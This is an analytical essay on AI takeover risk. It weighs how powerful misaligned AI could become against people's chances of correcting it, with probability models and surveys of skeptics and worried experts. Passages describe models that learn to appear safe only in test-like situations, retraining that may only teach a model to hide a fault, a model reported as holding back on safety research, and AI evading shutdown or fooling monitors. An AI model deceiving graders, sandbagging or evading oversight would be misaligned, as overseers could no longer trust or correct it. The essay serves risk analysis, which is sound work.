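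Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small number of realistic conversations to a model's usual training and rewarded traits such as truthfulness in them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* (2026) reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, including tests of deception and flattery. Belrose had said that everything depends on how well training generalises. Here it generalised well, since training on health conversations alone improved results in other fields. Later attempts to make the model harmful were also less effective.

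A model that had only learned that graders like truthfulness could also show many of those 44 improvements. The trained model's resistance to harmful retraining makes it more plausible that its motives improved, but doesn't rule out that it only learned what graders like.

Retraining a model to repair its motives has the same problem Carlsmith finds with penalising lies, because a reward-seeking model may learn only which lies graders punish. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, found that models could learn to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, sometimes with no drop in their normal scores. Some of the shortcuts spread through further training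 or became harder to remove once learned.

White-box access gives developers another way to check a repair, as in the o3 study. After training a model to be honest, they can make two copies, teach them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and see whether both stay honest. But if developers rewarded models for passing this check, a reward-seeking model could again score as well as an honest one.

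## How time to act links power and correction

The two questions from the beginning sort the five arguments as follows. The last column applies only to the power part of each argument.

| Argument | Power | Correction | Prevention | Ceiling or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited headroom | Yes, mainly | Only if people use a slow rise | No | Offered as a ceiling, but the evidence supports a delay |
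| Institutional control | Yes, through standing limits | Yes, through limits people impose on suspicion | No | Delay |
| AI as normal technology | Yes, mainly | Yes | No | Delay, for as long as people keep the limits in place |
| Gradual progress | No | Yes, mainly | No | Neither |
| White-box control | No | Yes, when developers retrain a faulty system | Yes, mainly | Neither |

On present evidence, none of the arguments establishes a limit on how powerful AI could become, so much depends on what people do with the time they have. The power and correction columns are therefore more closely linked than the table suggests.

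### Capability and opposition

Carlsmith observes that whether an AI's attempt to seize power succeeds depends on how capable the AI is and how much opposition it meets. An AI that could have broken into any network of 2021 might fail to break into the networks of its own time, because defenders will have had years to improve them, with AI to help. Better oversight therefore raises the takeover threshold. If banks get much better at spotting payments that an AI agent has disguised, an AI has to be more capable to steal the same amount.

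Weaker AI systems are easier to correct, so anything that keeps an AI weak, such as narrow access, helps its overseers. But an AI whose faults go unnoticed may get wider access, which makes it harder to stop once someone notices them. Carlsmith compares such a system to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory. Unlike a bridge failure, which does limited harm, an escaped virus becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

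Faster AI progress can shift the balance between AI systems and their overseers even if nobody becomes less careful. Carlsmith points out that a lead of a few months may bring a larger absolute advantage when AI improves quickly. Suppose overseers rely on AI tools that are three months older than the system they are watching. The newer system is 19% more capable than the tools if capability (on some suitable scale) doubles every year, and twice as capable if it doubles every three months.

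### Chances to repair a fault

A small model makes the link between time and correction more exact. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose developers go through T rounds of building, using and testing AI before it reaches the takeover threshold, and that in each round they have a chance q of finding a dangerous fault and truly fixing it. The chance that AI reaches the threshold with the fault still there is

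P(uncorrected) = (1 − q)^T.

If q is 30%, this is 34% for three rounds and 3% for ten. Time is then extremely valuable.

But Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings. If q starts at 30% and halves every round, the chance of arriving uncorrected after three rounds is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925, or 55%. It falls to about 51% after ten rounds and would stay there however many more followed, because the later chances of a repair are so small.

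Detection could also improve, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The last row of the table assumes that the chance of a repair starts at only 10% and rises by five percentage points every round.

| Chance of a repair in each round | Uncorrected after 3 rounds | Uncorrected after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% throughout | 34% | 3% |
| 30% at first, halving every round | 55% | 51% |
| 10% at first, rising by 5 points every round | 61% | 2% |

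The people who started badly are in the worst position after three rounds but the best after ten. We therefore can't infer much about the risk from a claim that AI will take longer to become dangerous unless we also know whether detection is getting better or worse. In this model, a delay changes only T, and if q is zero, AI arrives uncorrected however large T is.

The model assumes that the rounds are independent, that there is only one problem, and that fixes last. All three assumptions are probably too optimistic.

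The chance of correction depends on whether the rounds are independent. If developers are equally likely to have a method that works 60% of the time or one that never works, the average chance of a repair in the first round is still 30%. But the chance that the AI is still uncorrected after ten rounds rises from 3% to 50%, because repeating a useless method achieves nothing. The number of faults also matters. If there are ten separate faults, each with a steady 30% chance of repair per round, the chance that at least one survives all ten rounds is 25%. Several faults seem more realistic than one, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the test for exceeding its permissions and then turned out to be holding back on safety research.

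A fix that doesn't last is the hardest case for developers to detect. If retraining only teaches an AI to hide a fault, the developers will record the fault as repaired and stop looking for it. But the fault remains, and q may be close to zero from then on.

### How long a round lasts

Faster AI research can reduce the chances of correction in two ways. If a repair takes people a fixed amount of time, faster progress leaves time for fewer repairs. If every new AI model counts as a round, the number of rounds may stay the same, but people have less time in each, so the chance of correction per round (q) falls. The two effects can be about the same size. Cutting ten rounds to three, with q at 30%, leaves a 34% chance of no correction. Keeping all ten rounds but lowering q to 10% leaves a 35% chance.

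There is now some direct evidence about the speed of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The AI under test only described the experiments it wanted, and the same separate AI wrote and ran the code in every run, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each task, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

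The main measure is how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. If the expert needs 20 hours on a chip and the AI needs 10, the AI scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight tasks. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

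A second measure in the same study ignores computing time and counts only the quality of the final result. On that measure, the doubling time has been about 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The recent change is therefore mostly that AI reaches an expert's result sooner. That still matters for correction, because faster research brings the next model sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into an existing forecasting model, a step they call naive, its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A change of that size would leave about 19 fewer months to repair faults.

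*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects further signs of acceleration. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, which is likely an overstatement, according to the paper. In an April 2026 comparison, the same model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50%, or parity, for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This last figure measures OpenAI's use of AI and is only indirect evidence of how much faster its research goes.

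According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), one leading developer's present hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. This assumes that such AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. But more labour may not bring a proportional gain. In fields from computer hardware to drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more work as researchers used up the easy discoveries. A few tasks that are hard to automate could also delay all the rest. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but concludes that AI progress could still accelerate radically.

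If it does, most of the time for repairs will come early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period of 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientific ability in every field. It assumes that research with the same computing power goes ten times as fast at the end as at the start, and that growth in computing power alone would double the pace every year. These assumptions imply that the first quarter of the rise in capability takes about 11 months, the second four, the third two, and the last quarter only one.

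OpenAI needed about two months after the Hugging Face break-in to produce a new test and a model that passed it. At that rate, developers could complete five repairs during the first quarter of the rise and none during the last. Progress in this scenario is smooth, with no sudden jump to watch for, but the people in charge would have the least time to act when the systems were most capable.

AI might also speed up repairs, which would make up for some of the lost time, but there is less evidence on this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans. The test covers only 92 pairs and measures agreement with experts,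 who may be wrong about which proposals would work, so it does not show that AI is bad at safety research.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results. Some safety work fits that description, including their task on adversarial prompts, but finding out whether a model has a hidden motive does not. If AI speeds up work with quick feedback more than other work, it will speed up building stronger systems more than finding and correcting hidden motives, which is the kind of repair that matters most here.

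### What a delay is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) presents a model in which delay can even do harm. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control. Part of this risk comes from having a capable system in use at all, and it grows with every month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger system, and depends on how large the step is rather than how long it takes.

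Spreading the same steps over more months therefore makes the steps no less dangerous and adds months of exposure. If the risk of catastrophe is a steady 1% a month, a year of exposure brings an 11% risk. Extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to reduce the danger, so if the company spends that year only serving customers, people get nothing in return for the risk.

Delaying development to do safety research can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path some months late. Because computing power grows fourfold in a year in this scenario, a company that starts a year late needs only one eighth of its computing power to repeat that path, instead of half. Most of the rest can go to safety. Even if safety research is only as productive as the policy's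 guarantees require, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of services.

Gan also calculates when no policy would be good enough. Suppose a regulator wants to hold the danger to roughly 1% a month and allows at most a year of delay, because a rival might otherwise catch up. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, that takes 17 months with all computing power devoted to it. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot meet both limits, whatever the company does.

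Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and other inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, so the percentages are no more reliable than those judgements. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge keeps protecting later, stronger systems, which is another form of the assumption that fixes keep working. If early knowledge loses its value, Gan finds, the policy needs research to be more productive. Safety research also includes learning to give AI the intended goals, so a delay would help with prevention as well as correction.

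### Multiplying the chances of failure

The same dependence on time affects estimates of the overall risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues try out different probabilities that each of four layers of safety (technical barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight) will hold. If every layer has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. A ninefold difference in each layer's chance of failing therefore becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the risk of destruction.

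Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is too confident. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that barriers or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk down to 5%, they must also believe that alignment and oversight together give humanity a 75% chance of survival if barriers and a ban fail. That is a high estimate for someone who doubts both alignment and oversight.

The conditional chances already allow for dependence between the layers, but it is easy to lose this by judging each layer separately and multiplying the results. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each layer has an 80% chance of failing if it is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each layer then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying those chances gives the same 6.25% as before. But the chance that all four fail is the average of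 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is 21%. If the first layer fails, progress is probably fast, so the chance that the next one fails rises from 50% to 68%. Speed is a plausible common cause of failure because faster progress brings powerful AI sooner and leaves less time to agree on a ban, learn to align systems or build oversight.

Dependence can also help, because a failure of oversight that people survive may frighten them into a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety system stops it, nobody feels much alarm, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned further development in time. They conclude that people worried about AI should prepare to turn accidents into lasting rules. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they do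 not favour causing accidents.

An accident is most likely to have this effect if AI clearly caused it and no small change to the system would have prevented it. These conditions are hard to meet. After the Hugging Face break-in, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, and that kind of explanation supports building better sandboxes rather than a ban.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four layers may not be the only ways to survive, so multiplying their chances of failure gives an upper limit on the risk. They omit, for example, a world with many powerful AI systems in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. The extra layer would also depend on the existing ones, because alignment must have worked for at least some powerful systems.

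Before AI passes the takeover threshold, more time gives people more chances to make repairs, but after that each year is another chance for oversight to fail. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure in 1,000 years is 63%. If the yearly risk started there but halved every decade, the total would stay near 2% however long humanity lasted. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because developers tend to treat a safe system as a reason to build a more powerful one, and new abilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

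## What skeptics and worried experts say divides them

Probabilities like these depend on what people believe about AI, and a few projects have tried to find out exactly where skeptics and worried experts disagree. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*: Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland. Members of both groups had first spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

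### Agreement about today's AI

Both sides write that nobody has solved alignment and that, on the current course, AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned and not giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. So neither side currently relies on preventing misalignment. The point about evaluations also weakens the objection that people will correct AI in time, because people can't correct misalignment they haven't found. The remaining option is to limit AI's power, which both sides describe as something people have to do.

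Skeptics and worried experts disagree about stronger AI. They define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning new tasks and working by itself, and do it just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Question | *AI 2027* side | Normal-technology side | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because building it takes long feedback from use in the real world | Timing |
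| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, hold it back | Power, as a delay |
| Will controls other than alignment work on superhuman AI? | They will fail as AI becomes more superhuman | They will help people manage AI's effects | Power and correction |

Much of the third difference depends on the first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. They are confident in controls for AI that improves gradually through use, but they don't extend that confidence to strong AGI that arrives in 2030.

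The disagreement over controls also mixes two kinds of objection, because controls include both standing limits, such as passwords, and monitors that alert staff. *AI 2027* does not specify which would fail first. Someone could expect AI to get past every password while people still catch it afterwards, or expect passwords to hold long after AI has learned to fool its monitors.

Both sides signed a statement predicting that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's matrix multiplication proofs came about a year after the statement, so the prediction was too cautious, at least for mathematics. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position more than the other side's because theirs depends on slow progress, although they would reply that mathematics requires unusually little feedback from the real world.

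### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gives a probability for each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The AI he has in mind makes plans, understands how power would help it, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

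| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
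| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The fifth premise comes closest to the claim that AI could overpower humanity, and Carlsmith gives it only 40%, for two kinds of reason. The first is about power. AI systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, may still be far too weak to disempower everyone. The second is about correction. He thinks the world might respond adequately once it has suffered such damage. He combines both reasons in a single 60% chance that the premise is false. He could have reached his 40% by giving the systems an 80% chance of having the ability and people a 50% chance of failing to stop them, or by giving the systems a 50% chance and people an 80% chance.

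His reasons for doubting his fourth premise are also mixed, including that people may respond well to earlier warning shots and that the systems' abilities may be limited.

Superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with his 21%. Their estimates for the other three were lower than his, by a factor of 2.6 on the fourth, 8 on the fifth and 2.4 on the sixth. The fifth premise, where they disagreed most, covers both how much power AI would gain and whether people would correct it in time, so we can't tell from the figures whether the superforecasters thought AI would be too weak or expected people to stop it. If they had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise and changed nothing else, the product of their six estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%.

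Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on the low figure for the sixth premise, which he regards as largely an ethical question about how bad a future without human control would be.

When superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures don't have to match, since a different person may be in the middle for each premise. But the gap could also arise if splitting a claim into many steps lowers people's estimates. Forecasters may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, or may hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Lifland had raised a related concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thought Carlsmith's breakdown framed the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when one could instead ask what it would take to reach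 a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith's own total ranges from about 1% to about 40%, depending on whether he uses low or high guesses for the premises. The superforecasters' written arguments didn't move him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He still became somewhat more skeptical of his own view, because superforecasters generally seem to arrive at lower numbers than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A reader who had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament on existential risk disputed that the engagement was deep, saying that their group had hardly argued at all.

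### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run that tournament, followed it with a study that gave people much more time to argue. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

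At the start of the study, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The researchers had picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show what experts in general believe. The study is useful because it records why they disagreed. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

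Most of the written disagreement was about four questions:

- how soon AI will become capable enough, which is about timing;
- how often AI will have goals that give it a reason to kill everyone, which is about prevention;
- whether killing everyone will stay very hard even for advanced AI, which is about power;
- how well society will respond, which is about correction.

On whether AI would have enough power, skeptics stressed how widely people are scattered. One mentioned Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 in northern Canada reachable only by air or sea. Another pointed out that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at subsistence level, so more than seven million people would remain even if everyone else died. Concerned participants answered that a superintelligent AI could first reshape the world so that fewer people lived out of reach, and that it would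 think of methods no human can.

The skeptics make a good point about extinction, but AI could take control of the future without killing anyone in a remote city such as Iqaluit. The study counted only extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI government that kept people alive and prosperous would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to see takeover as more likely relative to catastrophe in this narrow sense.

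On correction, one skeptic compared society to an immune system. He said that an AI doing something bad would not be enough to raise his forecast, because the incident would also provoke a response. Concerned participants replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and cited the near misses of the Cold War. Still, six of them lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

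A recorded call between two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Wesley, shows how hard it can be to find the source of a low risk estimate. Blake, a skeptic, said current safeguards did not look sufficient and he didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. He guessed the effort would be haphazard and partly effective. Wesley accepted that people might turn out not to need the safeguards, but could not see how Blake got from there to a risk of one in a thousand. When the moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for humans.

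Blake's estimate evidently didn't rest on correction alone. The wider disagreement resembles Lifland's complaint about framing. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while some in the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that the skeptics' case is easier to make because they can say that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas the concerned group has to explain why the future will differ from the past.

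### Four centuries between capability and control

The two groups were much closer on capability. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

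The typical skeptic therefore expected AI to become very capable this century but to take some 350 years or more after that to become the dominant force. Some skeptics expected this delay partly because they thought physical abilities would matter as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. They seem to be arguing more about how long AI will take to gain power than about a limit on how much it can gain. One skeptic said that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The concerned group's figure was 40%, so most of the disagreement disappears over that period.

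### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. They scored each crux by how much its outcome would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. That depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would change those estimates.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried expert by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The 2026 tests in which OpenAI's models took over a simulated network are relevant to part of this question, but they did not show a model copying itself or resisting shutdown.

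A small effect was partly unavoidable, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%. The researchers also asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how participants would react to several surprises together.

The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if an event happens ("yes") and if it doesn't. Participants supplied the "yes" figures, and the researchers calculated the others from the participants' answers.

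| Event by 2030 | Mainly about | Skeptics: yes / no | Concerned: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Power | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Top superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | Power | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Prevention | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 24% |
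| New AI regulation | Correction | 0.10% / 0.14% | 18% / 28% |

A solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but leave the typical skeptic's estimate unchanged. News about deadly technology would roughly quadruple the skeptics' estimate without affecting the concerned group's. This fits the idea that skeptics were relying on AI lacking the means to overpower humanity, while concerned participants assumed it would have the means and worried about its goals. It also helps explain why eight weeks of discussion achieved so little. A concerned participant who explained why alignment is hard was addressing a question that didn't affect the typical skeptic's estimate.

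The concerned participants also considered warning shots, defined as AI killing people in two separate incidents, the later one deadlier. Their median estimate if this happened was 37% in a ten-minute forecast and 17% in a more careful forecast on a stricter version of the question. Oddly, the 17% is lower than their estimate if no such incidents occurred. Only seven or eight of them answered each version, so this may be noise. But a forecaster could raise their estimate because a deadly incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, or lower it because the incident gives people a reason to act.

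Some events surprised both groups without bearing on their dispute. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 20%. On any ordinary reading, AI had done so by 2026, but both groups had said that this would barely change their estimates of the risk.

For each group, the most informative possible event by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves (superforecasters for the skeptics, alignment researchers for the concerned). This could be sensible, since respected colleagues usually have reasons for changing their minds, but it also means that a person's estimate may partly reflect whom they trust.

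### Tools, agents and the off switch

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a larger survey that gives a rougher picture of opinion among AI researchers. Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that supported the survey. People with strong feelings about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

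Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch off any that misbehaved, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

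| Statement | Agree | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Timing |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | Prevention |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | Correction, and partly power |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | Rejects a prevention objection |
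| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | Could be any |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | None |

None of the nine statements in the survey directly addresses whether AI would be strong enough to overpower people. The closest is the one about switching AI off, but it is worded as though the bad behaviour has already been discovered. A respondent could agree with it because they think AI will be too weak to resist or because they expect people to act quickly, and could disagree because they expect nobody to notice in time.

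Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn such terms. Some correlations were also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as staying in operation) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

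Teaching people the arguments hardly changed their views either. Field tested this by having respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or technology. The skeptics in the eight-week study are stronger evidence against the explanation that unfamiliarity with the arguments causes the disagreement. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned the other side's case, but barely changed their estimates.

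### Separating "could not" from "would be stopped"

Other accounts of expert opinion leave the same ambiguity. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reports that some experts find it implausible that society will lose control of AI, some find it likely, and some think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. An expert in the first group may believe that AI will be too weak to take control, that people will stop it, or that it will never have a reason to try. *Why They Disagree* sorts arguments from podcast debates by type of premise (definitional, factual, causal or moral), but a causal premise can support any of these three beliefs.

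Two survey questions would separate power from correction:

1. Suppose that by 2070 many of the most capable AI systems have goals that conflict with human control, and that nobody notices or repairs this. Ordinary limits such as passwords and access rules stay in place. What is the chance that these systems permanently take control of the future from humans by 2070?
2. Suppose that such systems exist and would succeed by 2070 if nobody noticed. What is the chance that people notice and stop or repair them first?

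Both questions are about control, so survivors in remote places don't affect the answers. Both also specify a date, so that respondents who expect only a delay aren't confused with those who expect a limit on AI's power. Some people will still find it hard to imagine that nobody notices a takeover in progress, and researchers would have to tell them to assume it.

If p is the answer to question 1 and c the answer to question 2, the chance that the systems take control is p × (1 − c). A respondent who answers 10% and 50% gets 5%, the superforecasters' figure for Carlsmith's fifth premise. So does one who answers 50% and 90%. Suppose both then learn that people are only half as likely to catch and stop misaligned AI as they had thought. The first respondent, who mostly doubted AI's power, goes from 5% to 7.5%, and the second, who was counting on correction, goes to 27.5%.
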